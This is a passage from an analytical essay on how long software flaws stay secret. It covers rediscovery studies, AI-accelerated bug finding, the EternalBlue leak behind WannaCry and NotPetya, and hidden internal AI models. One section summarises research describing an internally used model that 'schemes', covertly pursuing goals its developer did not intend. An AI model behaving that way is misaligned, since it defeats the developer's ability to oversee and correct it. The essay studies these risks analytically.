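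How the holder got the flaw may matter more. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outside researchers, and seven became public after an average of less than a year and a half. Nine is a very small sample, but the result fits the earlier concern about flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements.

### Evidence from duplicate bug reports

Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to software makers. If two people independently report the same flaw before it becomes public, the maker's records show a duplicate. In February 2011, for example, a member of the Chrome community reported a flaw in the browser, and a Microsoft researcher reported the same one 11 days later.

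The data covered more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, nearly all rated high or critical in severity. Overall, 12.7% had at least one duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had two duplicates among 57 flaws.

These figures come from the revised version of October 2017. The July version relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug database, but some of those duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own testing system, and others were repeat reports from the same person. For the revision, the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the flaw. The rates for Chrome and Firefox fell, but they still concluded that rediscovery was more common than earlier estimates of 1% to 9%.

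The two studies measure different things.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws studied** | 207 with exploits, from one private group | More than 2,600 that people reported to software makers |
| **What counts as rediscovery** | Somebody else makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw to its maker |
| **Time others had to find it** | Up to 14 years | From the first report until the flaw became public |
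| **Main result** | Median loss of 5.7% a year | 12.7% had at least one duplicate |

The 12.7% figure from Herr and colleagues is the share of flaws that had duplicate reports, not the chance that others will find a secret flaw within a year. The paper nonetheless calls its results annualized and compares them with RAND's yearly figure. Once a flaw is public, nobody has much reason to report it again, so the count stops. Keeping the flaws secret longer would have produced more duplicates. But more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so it would be wrong to assume that the early pace would have continued.

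The people searching were also different. Bug hunters often examine the same popular products with the same automated tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that makers of private exploits look for different flaws and rely more on reading code by hand. Others might therefore take longer to find a flaw in a government stockpile than one that a bug hunter reports.

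The studies led to opposite advice. In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, Clary (2017) argued that if RAND's numbers match the agencies' experience, prompt disclosure brings fairly small benefits, and a review board acting in good faith might rarely vote for it. When the first version of the Harvard study came out, Herr told CyberScoop that because the rediscovery rate was so high, the government should keep fewer flaws secret or examine its decisions more aggressively.

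### The rival who keeps quiet

Neither study measured how often Russian or Chinese agencies find the same flaws and keep them secret, which is what the NSA most needs to know. RAND compared one private collection with public knowledge, and the Harvard study compared flaws reported by different people. If a foreign agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws in 2008 and used it quietly for years, RAND would have recorded that flaw as still secret.

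This doesn't necessarily mean that the true rate is higher. Clary points out that American agencies and their rivals have different targets, so they may search different software, and public discovery could then overstate the risk from a foreign agency. But Ablon and Bogart note that researchers who use the same techniques can find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Two intelligence agencies' methods may resemble each other more than they resemble a bug hunter's. Settling the question would require comparing several private stockpiles, which Ablon and Bogart describe as the ideal.

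The Shadow Brokers' leak exposed part of the NSA's stockpile. Herr and colleagues note that attackers had already been using one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on this figure because nobody knows how much of the stockpile leaked. Even if the five flaws were a random sample, so few cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

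Clary adds that RAND's estimate leaves out theft. A flaw that others would take ten years to find can become public tomorrow if someone steals the file describing it.

### From one flaw to a store of flaws

A small yearly risk adds up. If others find a flaw with probability *r* each year, and the risk is the same every year, the probability that they find it within *t* years is:

P(t) = 1 − (1 − r)^t

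If the chance that someone else finds a flaw in any given year is r, the chance that nobody finds it in t years is (1 − r)^t. With RAND's figure of 5.7% a year, the chance that nobody finds it in five years is 0.943^5, or about 0.75, which leaves about a 25% chance that somebody does. An official deciding about a single flaw might accept that risk.

If an agency holds 100 such flaws and discoveries are independent, the chance that all of them stay secret for a year is 0.943^100, or about 0.3%. The agency should expect others to find five or six of them in that time, even though each one is unlikely to be found.

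One flaw often leads researchers to others like it, so discoveries aren't independent. After the 2015 disclosure of Stagefright, a flaw that let attackers take over an Android phone with a media message, researchers found related flaws that the first patch had not fixed, and several of these had more than one finder. Such links make losses less frequent but larger. In the extreme case, where finding one flaw reveals all 100, the holder has a 5.7% chance each year of losing the whole stockpile.

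A stockpile usually loses flaws to rediscovery a few at a time. Someone who independently finds a flaw the NSA holds gets that flaw but none of the agency's other tools. Rediscovery alone therefore gives little support to the fourth premise of the argument about hidden accumulation, which is that the whole stockpile becomes usable at once.

### Why 6.9 years and 5.7% do not fit together

RAND's two headline figures, a yearly risk of 5.7% and a mean life of 6.9 years, don't follow from each other, though people often quote them together as if they did. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the mean life of a flaw is −1/ln(1 − r) years. At 5.7%, that is about 17 years. A mean life of 6.9 years would require a yearly risk of about 13.5%.

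Part of the gap arises because the two figures are based on different sets of flaws. The 6.9-year figure is based on 127 exploits that had either become public or were still secret in maintained software. The yearly calculation used a wider group of 192, including flaws that programmers had removed by accident and others of unknown status. Since nobody had recorded these additional flaws as exposed, including them lowers the share that became public.

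The yearly calculation also included flaws that BUSBY found partway through a window, so others had less than a full year to discover them. The 5.7% figure is a median, which makes it a poor guide to the worst years. Losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median. When Ablon and Bogart tried 30-day windows, the median loss was zero because most months passed without a discovery, and using that zero in the formula would imply that others never find any of the flaws.

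The risk of exposure may also change as a flaw ages. If the risk were constant and the mean lifetime were 6.9 years, a quarter of flaws would become public within two years, but in the data this took only a year and a half. Ablon and Bogart also noticed that many of the exposed flaws had become public within their first year, but they drew no firm conclusion because the newest flaws had not yet existed long enough to become public at a later age. The difference between 1.5 and 2 years is too small to explain why one method gives more than twice the yearly risk of the other. Most of that gap probably comes from how the figures were constructed.

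13.5% is the better starting point for a flaw in software that somebody still maintains. The 5.7% rate describes a typical year for a mixed stock. The table applies the formula to both rates and to an invented rate of 30%, to show the effect of much faster rediscovery.

| Yearly risk for each flaw | One flaw found within five years | At least one of 10 found within a year | At least one of 100 found within a year |
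|---|---|---|---|
| **5.7%** | 25% | 44% | 99.7% |
| **13.5%** | 52% | 77% | Almost certain |
| **30%** | 83% | 97% | Almost certain |

How large a stockpile can grow also depends on which rate is used. The agency in the earlier example finds 20 flaws a year, so its stockpile would level off at about 350 flaws if it lost 5.7% of them each year, and at about 150 if it lost 13.5%.

### Faster rediscovery in 2026

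Both studies describe a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person or a purpose-built testing tool. In 2026, many people can point the same few AI models at the same code. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported in April, which let shoppers at an online store complete purchases without paying. The company told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who sorted such reports told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days.

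Ten honest researchers had reported the flaw before Anand, and he asked how many others had found it and kept quiet. Nobody knows, and both 2017 studies also leave out people who keep their finds secret. One flaw in one shop is weak evidence about rates of rediscovery, especially since a checkout that charges nothing may have been easy to spot. But it does show that the older assumption of a single finder can be badly wrong.

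A more serious case involved the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a kernel flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. The flaw gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim was preparing to disclose another kernel flaw, Dirty Frag. He had agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to withhold the details for five days while they prepared patches.

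The embargo lasted only hours. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it, and no distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. It is unclear how far AI contributed to these discoveries, and publishing Copy Fail may have drawn researchers to similar code. Either way, people running Linux lost almost all of the five days.

In November 2026, two organisations that report many flaws decided that the usual 90-day disclosure deadline was too long. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* reports that Google's Project Zero said AI had increased the risk of several parties, including malicious ones, finding the same bug. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, also reports that the team will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days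 from January 2028.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* originally set a default limit of 90 days for flaws that its models found. Anthropic has since cut this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. According to ITPro, the company said it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved and no longer expected a flaw to stay private for months.

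These decisions are better evidence than a single anecdote, because both organisations handle large numbers of flaws and can see when somebody else reports the same one. But neither announcement, as ITPro quotes it, gives a rate to compare with 5.7% or 12.7%. The decisions also concern flaws that AI models can find. If vendors fix those quickly, the flaws left in a government's stockpile will increasingly be ones that current models miss, and these may stay secret for longer, at least until a better model arrives.

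A shorter deadline matters most when many flaws are unpatched. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, so up to 4,458 could still be open. Even at the old rate of 5.7% a year, others would find about 64 of them in 90 days and 21 in 30 days, and the 2026 reports suggest that the real numbers would be higher.

Some defenders doubt that software makers can keep up. ITPro quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins warning that the added pressure could eventually make maintainers burn out and give up. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one, which took 31. Her experience is compatible with Anthropic's long list if maintainers can handle a few well-documented reports much faster than they can handle thousands.

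The reasoning behind the deadlines also applies to flaws that governments keep secret, though the deadlines don't bind governments. The American board reconsiders a secret flaw once a year. If a flaw that AI can find may not stay private for 90 days, several others could find it between reviews.

Faster rediscovery won't necessarily shrink stockpiles, because AI also helps agencies find flaws. In the earlier model, the stock levels off at the number of flaws found each year divided by the fraction lost each year. If AI multiplied both by five, an agency would find 100 flaws and lose 28.5% of its stock each year, so the stock would still level off at about 350. But the agency would replace its flaws much more often, and far more of them would reach other people each year.

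### How quickly AI developers catch up

The closest equivalent to rediscovery for an AI capability is another developer building a model that can do the same thing. OpenAI's o1 is a useful example because the dates are public. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, having trained the model by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI described the general approach but kept the training details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

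On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding problems. R1 came out 130 days after the preview of o1 and 46 days after OpenAI released the full version in December.

OpenAI's lead was longer than the 130 days between its September release and DeepSeek's R1, since it had to train and test the model before releasing it. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, which saved them from spending money on dead ends. A completely secret method might have stayed exclusive for longer. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models (distillation), so R1 may not have been a fully independent rediscovery.

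Researchers also measure the delay across many models, usually by comparing the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the leading models' overall scores. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

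These delays are less than a tenth of RAND's 6.9 years, but they don't measure how long an AI secret lasts. A catch-up time is the gap between two models reaching the same score, whereas a rediscovery rate is the chance that someone finds a particular secret within a given time. A competitor can reach that score with a different training method, leaving the first developer's method secret. It can also match the score without matching every ability, including the one that worries people most.

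The risk also follows a different pattern over time. If it were constant, a secret with a mean life of five and a half months would have a 17% chance of coming out in the first month and an 11% chance of lasting more than a year. But competing AI developers work towards a capability deliberately rather than finding it at random, and they need time to gather computing power and train a model, so the chance of a match starts near zero and rises steeply after a few months. A developer with a new lead is probably less likely to lose it in the first weeks than under a constant risk, and more likely to lose it later.

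Average lags are also too short if they leave out capabilities that no open-weight model has yet matched. RAND solved the same problem with survival analysis. The open-weight lag can also overstate how long a capability stays exclusive, because another company may match a model privately months before anyone releases open weights, just as a foreign agency may find a flaw years before a bug hunter reports it. The lag measures how long outsiders wait before they can run the capability freely, but it is a much weaker guide to how long a developer stays ahead of its closest competitor.

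The two cases differ most in what others gain when exclusivity ends. A researcher who rediscovers a flaw in a stockpile gains only that flaw, but a developer that catches up with an unreleased model may gain most of its capabilities, including the ability to find thousands of flaws. The developer can do this without stealing anything, although it first has to spend months training its own model.

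## How the EternalBlue leak led to WannaCry and NotPetya

Estimates of how long a flaw stays secret leave out theft. Somebody stole an exploit called EternalBlue from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers put it online in April 2017. Within eleven weeks, North Korean hackers had built it into WannaCry and Russian hackers had built it into NotPetya, and both attacks had spread around the world.

### More than five years of secret use

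EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the Daily Herald's version of a Washington Post investigation, quotes former NSA employees anonymously. They said the agency used the exploit for more than five years, so it probably had it by early 2012. One called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

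Early versions of EternalBlue often crashed the target's computer. NSA hackers nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen", after the Windows error screen, and at first needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The agency made it more stable over the next few years. Some officials worried about the damage it could do if others obtained it and discussed whether to tell Microsoft. One former employee feared that a target would notice the exploit and use it against the United States, where a single foothold could have exposed the entire Defense Department.

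The NSA kept the flaw secret anyway. The VEP formally existed, but only the NSA reviewed flaws until 2013, so in the early years it probably made this decision alone. It is unclear whether the flaw ever went to the interagency review that the Obama administration started in 2014.

### From the first leak to the patch

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published their first set of tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Fortune (2016) reported that these tools exploited flaws in products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Some officials suspected another leaker like Edward Snowden, and others suspected a Russian break-in at NSA headquarters, but investigators came to doubt both theories. The FBI found that Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, had taken large amounts of classified data, allegedly including nearly all the agency's hacking tools. Former officials said the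 leaked tools were identical to ones he had taken, but it is unclear how the Shadow Brokers got them.

After the first release, the Obama administration decided that the NSA should alert the companies whose products had the flaws. A former senior official told the Post that the exploits had already lost some of their intelligence value. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, though the Post article gives no date. Microsoft delayed its February 2017 updates, and on 14 March it released MS17-010, which fixed the flaw. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explained that an attacker could run code on a computer by sending specially crafted messages to its file-sharing service.

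Few people outside the government had reason to treat this update as exceptional. Two days later, the US government notice *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (CISA, 2017) encouraged users to install the update but did not mention a stolen exploit. A round-up by the security firm Trend Micro highlighted a different update to the same file-sharing service and mentioned MS17-010 only in passing.

The Shadow Brokers released the large final cache on 14 April, 31 days after the patch, according to CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team. It contained EternalBlue, the related exploits EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, a backdoor called DoublePulsar, and FuzzBunch, a program for managing the tools. By then EternalBlue was an n-day exploit, useful only against machines that lacked the patch.

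### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

A computer that shares files has to accept messages from other computers without asking its user each time. If one of those messages can take over the computer, the attack works without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. The infected machine can then attack every other machine it can reach. A program that copies itself this way is called a worm. The NSA never intended EternalBlue to spread by itself, according to the Post, but the makers of WannaCry added code that made it do so.

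WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, reported that it had affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gave a later figure of more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) cited losses of about $4 billion without explaining the calculation.

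The best records come from England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked staff at 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected, but many shut down email and other systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices.

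Five trusts had to send ambulances to other hospitals. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500, based on the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients and told investigators that none had paid the ransom. Nobody had calculated the total cost to the NHS.

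Thomas Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, initially said that the attackers had delivered WannaCry through phishing emails. emptywheel's *Why did Tom Bossert claim WannaCry was spread via phishing* (2017) disputed this within days. Findings from NHS Digital, the IT body of Britain's NHS, support the objection, at least for the NHS. It confirmed that the worm had spread over the internet, including the broadband network linking NHS sites, and found no case of it spreading through the NHS email system.

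The researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the outbreak that same evening by activating a "kill switch" in WannaCry's code. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if the address responded. Hutchins registered the address, so WannaCry did not encrypt files on machines infected after that, as long as they could reach it.

The NHS figures give some idea of how much the kill switch helped. WannaCry locked systems at 34 trusts, 29 of them in two regions that it reached early in the day. At another 21 trusts, systems tried to contact the kill-switch address but did not lock, although some of these attempts may have come from security staff running checks. At a White House briefing that December, Bossert blamed North Korea for the attack and admitted that, to some degree, "we got lucky" with the kill switch.

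### NotPetya, 27 June 2017

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya 46 days after WannaCry. Its hackers had planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that the malware then reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes. Its purpose was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices.

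NotPetya combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, an already popular hacking tool that collects administrators' login details from a computer's memory. NotPetya could use EternalBlue to take over an unpatched machine, then use any login details it found there to get into patched machines on the same network. A company could therefore be at risk even if it had left only one computer unpatched.

To estimate the cost, Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and over 4,500 news articles for listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly. They found eight with usable data.

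| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Merck** | $670 million | Drug production, research and sales stopped for a time, and some vaccine orders went unfilled |
| **FedEx** | $400 million | Its European business, TNT Express, was still processing some work by hand six weeks later |
| **Maersk** | $300 million | Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| **Mondelez** | $180 million | The attack disrupted its food deliveries worldwide |
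| **Reckitt Benckiser** | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| **Nuance** | $92 million | Hospitals lost its dictation and transcription services |
| **Beiersdorf** | $43 million | Some sites had no email for days |
| **WPP** | $15 million | Separate internal systems limited the damage |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues then used a database of supply relationships to find the eight firms' customers, and conservatively estimated that the attack reduced those customers' profits by a further $7.3 billion. MLex reported $15 billion for the same customers, apparently from an earlier version of the study, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

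Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* gives a widely quoted total of $10 billion for NotPetya's damage but doesn't explain how it was calculated. The direct and customer losses in the study add up to $9.1 billion, but they can't confirm the larger figure because the study leaves out firms in Ukraine. The security company ESET said 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The US government claimed only "billions of dollars in damage" in a statement quoted by The Cipher Brief.

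### Four causes

The NSA kept the flaw secret and failed to guard the exploit. The Shadow Brokers then published a finished tool, and many owners still hadn't patched their machines 59 days after the fix. Removing some of these causes would have changed the outcome more than removing others.

The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities* argues that users would have had much more time to update if the NSA had told Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw five years earlier. Windows XP users would have benefited most, because Microsoft still supported XP in 2012 and could have sent them the fix as a routine update. By 2017 ordinary support had ended, and Microsoft issued a general patch for XP only after WannaCry struck. With early disclosure, WannaCry would still have infected some machines that hadn't been updated, but probably too few for it to spread as far.

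Reporting the EternalBlue flaw alone might not have been enough. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy relied on another flaw in the same file-sharing service, so the NSA would have had to report that one too. The agency would also have given up five years of intelligence that its former employees considered exceptional, and outsiders can't judge how valuable that intelligence was.

The NSA had another chance to disclose when the Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticised the agency for turning to disclosure only when it could no longer prevent a release. If the NSA had warned Microsoft that August and a fix had taken three months, computer owners would have had about six months to install it before WannaCry instead of two. The agency may have warned Microsoft early and the fix may have been slow, but we can't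 tell without a date for the warning.

**Failing to guard the exploit.** Without the theft, the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya would not have had EternalBlue in 2017 unless they had found the flaw themselves. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA from 2005 to 2014, said the government had to protect such tools better. But better security only reduces the chance of theft each year. If an agency has a 2% chance each year of losing its whole store (an invented figure), the chance of losing it within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

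A theft can also expose far more than a rediscovery does. Martin, for example, allegedly took almost the entire library. Keeping tools on separate systems would limit each loss but make the tools less convenient to use together.

The Shadow Brokers released a finished exploit. If they had only described the flaw, attackers would have needed time and skill to write their own. This might not have delayed the groups behind WannaCry and NotPetya for long, since both worked for governments and could have studied Microsoft's patch from 14 March. But a working exploit can still be unreliable, as the NSA's was at first. A worm needs one that takes over many machines without crashing them, and the NSA had spent years refining the leaked tool. Without it, both attacks would probably have come later or spread less widely, and less skilled attackers would have struggled to use the flaw.

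A CIA leak that spring is a rough comparison. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of internal documents about the CIA's hacking tools, but said it was withholding the code of working cyberweapons. The leak led to no attack on the scale of WannaCry, perhaps partly because the code was missing, though the CIA may also have had no exploit so well suited to a worm. An internal CIA review later concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

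WannaCry would have infected almost no machines if all owners had patched in time. Every NHS organisation it infected was running Windows that was unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which had a patch available, and NHS Digital had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. In a statement reproduced in ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and said basic IT security could have prevented it.

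Updating every machine would have been difficult. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still used Windows XP, including some MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Private firms delay updates too, often because they fear they will interfere with other software. Better firewall settings would have protected even the unpatched NHS organisations from infection.

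Full patching would have done less to stop NotPetya than WannaCry. NotPetya would still have entered companies through the backdoor in M.E.Doc, and it could still have used Mimikatz to collect login details. When it struck on 27 June, computer owners had had 105 days to install the patch and had seen what WannaCry did, yet NotPetya was still able to infect some machines using EternalBlue.

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure had worked, because the NSA told Microsoft and the company produced a patch. He faulted the lack of a public warning from a senior official about how serious the flaw was. A warning in March that someone had stolen an exploit for it might have persuaded more computer owners to install the patch. But it would also have shown attackers which patch to study, and the NHS's experience suggests that warnings have limits, since many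 trusts had not acted on alerts marked critical.

### Microsoft's charge and the government's reply

In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published on 14 May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed government stockpiling and compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. He also accepted that technology companies had the first responsibility for security and said customers had to keep their systems up to date.

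The missile comparison understates the problem in one way, because a thief steals an exploit by copying it. The original stays on the owner's computers, so the theft is harder to notice than a missing missile, and the thief can give copies to any number of people.

Bossert replied the next day, in a briefing transcribed by The American Presidency Project. He declined to discuss how the government handled flaws. He said the exploit was only one part of a larger tool that the attackers had assembled, and that the NSA had not built a tool "to hold ransom data". CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers* reports that in December he said the agency was "not at all" at fault. But Smith had accused the NSA of keeping a dangerous flaw open and then losing control of the exploit, not of writing ransomware.

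Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the Post it was "nonsense" to think that everything would be fine if the agency disclosed every flaw it found. WannaCry partly supports him, since it infected hundreds of thousands of computers after Microsoft had released a fix.

The NSA may still have been wrong to keep this flaw. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that a flaw in widely used software gives spies access to more targets but can also cause broader harm. EternalBlue was an extreme case on both counts, because it worked on a very common operating system and let malware spread without any action by users. Slow patching doesn't excuse the decision, because officials could expect many owners to update late and should have counted that delay among the risks. The White House published its revised charter for such decisions six months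 after WannaCry.

### A secret lost through use

The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to obtain NSA tools. In 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that the hacking group Buckeye had used a variant of the DoublePulsar backdoor in March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared and more than a year before they released DoublePulsar. Researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

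The first known attack was on a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later Buckeye attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two Windows flaws that were then zero-days. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy exploited one of them, which Microsoft fixed in MS17-010. Microsoft didn't patch the other until March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

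Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the backdoor. Buckeye's variant included code for newer versions of Windows than the leaked one did, so it probably didn't come from the same copy. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a few of the NSA's tools. Symantec thought the group might have captured network traffic during an NSA attack and built its own version from what it found. It considered a poorly secured NSA server or an insider a less likely source. Scoop's press release *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* presented the recovery of tools from an attack as fact, although Symantec's technical report called it only one possibility.

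If that explanation is right, an agency can lose a secret tool even if security at its own offices never fails. To use an exploit over a network, its hackers have to send it to someone else's computer, where a capable target may record it. Each operation adds to the risk, so more useful exploits, which an agency will want to use more often, are harder to keep secret. If each operation carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that the target captures the tool, the chance of at least one capture in 1,000 operations would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

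Buckeye used the tool to spy on a small number of organisations, and Symantec did not report that the tool was linked to the NSA until three years after the first known attack. The NSA had lost exclusive use of the tool, though its use by one rival did not cause a worldwide outbreak.

### Why the harm was so sudden

The NSA had spent years writing the exploits and making them more reliable, and anyone who downloaded the April 2017 release got the results without repeating that work. Copying the files took almost no effort and did not make them less useful to the next user. Symantec describes many attackers rushing to use the leaked tools, so defenders faced groups of very different skill and motive at the same time.

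For most of the five years, these defenders had no warning and no particular reason to isolate machines that shared files. The NSA's belated report to Microsoft then gave them 59 days to patch, which was too little for many organisations but enough for others. Critics quoted by the Post asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had released the exploits in 2014, or before Microsoft had a patch ready. A worm like WannaCry could then have attacked fully updated computers as well as outdated ones.

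Stockpiling does not fully explain how fast WannaCry spread. The worm crossed the world in a day because so many connected machines had the same flaw and it needed no help from their users. SQL Slammer spread even faster in 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, and no government stockpile was involved.

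## How unreleased AI capabilities build up and surface

The NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years, during which the exploit changed little except to become more reliable. An AI developer's unreleased capabilities keep improving, because the developer trains better models while it releases older ones. Whether outsiders experience those capabilities as a sudden jump depends on how far behind the developer they are and whether that gap changes.

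### Why developers hold models back

Testing alone can take months. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), collects the few public examples of models held before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it available only in early 2024, and used the prototype for safety research in the meantime. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

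Serving customers takes up chips that a company could use for experiments or for training its next model, which can discourage release. But Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and only a few cents per query to run. A developer that has already paid for training therefore has good reason to sell as many answers as it can.

Developers are most likely to keep a model private for good if they want to use it in their own research. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and argue that income from customers might then look small by comparison. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that outsiders could not use.

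### The "hidden frontier" argument

In an August 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Delaney and Acharya argued that this motive reinforces itself. As internal models start doing AI research, each one helps build the next, so a fault or sabotage in one can pass to its successors. The better a model is at research, the more its owner gains by keeping it private, and the less outsiders know about the most important systems.

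They didn't expect competition to correct this. Strong security is expensive and slows a company down, rivals benefit from some of its security work without paying for it, and a company that starts only after a breach will finish too late. They wanted the US government to require companies to provide more information about their internal models and to help companies protect those models.

Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could end badly. In one, a company uses a model to build later models without knowing that it is "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In the other, a company gains so much economic and political power from its private models that it can disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

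They also point out that a developer may not know what its own model can do. Companies have less incentive to test a model thoroughly before their own staff use it than before the public does, and may discover its abilities only through that internal use. Some internal versions will carry out any request, including harmful ones. The NSA knew what EternalBlue did because its staff had built the tool for that purpose, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed at an AI company for months before anyone tried the right task.

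Releasing a model publicly would help uncover hidden abilities. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny exposes problems and often pushes companies to fix them, and that internal use produces no such signals.

None of this shows that the gap was growing in 2025. Stix and colleagues said they had little evidence, and they noted that companies were competing to release models quickly. They claimed that companies could instead start releasing less as they came to believe that the first to build human-level AI would win everything.

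### From a steady delay to a jump

A simple model shows when a private lead produces a public jump. Suppose the best model inside a laboratory improves by *g* points a year on some scale, and the public gets each improvement *d* years later. After *t* years, the laboratory has gained *gt* points and the public has gained *g*(*t* − *d*), which leaves a gap of *gd* points.

If the delay stays the same, so does the gap. Outsiders see progress at the laboratory's pace, only later, and they see no jump, no matter how much the laboratory is hiding.

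Now suppose the delay drops in a single day from *d*₁ to *d*₂, because of a leak or a decision to release early. Public capability then rises immediately by:

J = g × (d₁ − d₂)

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, can supply a value for *g*. Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A September 2026 update put the rate at about 14. At that rate, removing a six-month delay gives the public half a year's progress, or seven points, in one day.

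Real releases already come in steps. A developer that releases a model every four months with a constant delay raises the public score by about 4.7 points each time. If it shortened the delay by six months for one release, the score would rise by about 11.7 points. An observer who saw only that larger step might credit the developer with a breakthrough, even though progress inside the laboratory had continued at the same pace.

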